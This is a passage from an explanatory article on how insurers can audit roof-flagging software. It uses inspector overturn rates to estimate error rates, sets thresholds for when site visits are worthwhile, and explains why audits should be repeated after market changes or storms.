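In the earlier example, inspectors who were right about 85% of roofs overturned 36% of the software's findings. The formula gives (0.36 − 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.15) = 30%, which was the software's real error rate in that example. The correction widens the margin of error from just under five points to nearly seven.

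Inspecting unflagged houses shows what the software misses, but it gives a much rougher estimate. In the example of 100,000 homes, 500 of the 90,750 unflagged houses had bad roofs, so a random sample of 400 would contain about two of them. Even if inspectors found none, there could still be around 680 in the whole group. An insurer can learn more by sampling heavily from houses that narrowly avoided a flag, provided it weights the results to reflect how many such houses there are. It should also promise that nobody will lose cover because their house was selected, since owners would otherwise have good reason to refuse the inspection.

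### When the results call for more visits, or fewer

With the costs used earlier, a visit is worth its cost if more than 12% of findings are false. At that threshold, inspectors who judge nine in ten roofs correctly would overturn about 20% of findings.

| Overturned, of 400 | Overturn rate and margin | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15%, give or take 3.5 points | Stop routine visits for this finding, but keep visiting when owners object |
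| 80 | 20%, give or take 3.9 points | Continue visiting and enlarge the sample |
| 100 | 25%, give or take 4.2 points | Visit every flagged property before sending a notice |

The threshold for a visit is lower when a decision does more harm, so an insurer might stop making visits for price increases but still make them before ending a policy.

The insurer can also use the sample to check whether an owner's failure to object is a sign that the finding is correct, by calculating the overturn rate separately for owners who didn't object. If that rate is well below 20%, the insurer can fairly defend visiting only when an owner disputes a finding. If it is well above 20%, owners with sound roofs are losing cover without objecting, and the insurer needs to send inspectors without waiting for a complaint.

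An insurer that publishes its results should give the number of findings, disputes and visits along with the percentages. American health insurers don't have to give these counts for appeals, and KFF points out that a plan that reports reversing 0% of refusals may have rejected every appeal or received none.

One audit won't stay accurate for long. Liu found that in Cook County's southern suburbs, the relative over-assessment of cheaper homes shrank by nearly a fifth while the assessor's values stayed the same, because prices in the cheaper neighbourhoods had risen faster. Liu argues that audits should be timed to changes in the market as well as in the software. Roofs also change as owners replace them or storms damage them, so an insurer should repeat its sample after a major storm or a new set of images. It should also sample each region separately. The valuation model that halved the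 over-assessment of cheaper homes in Chicago had no detectable effect on it in the southern suburbs two years later.
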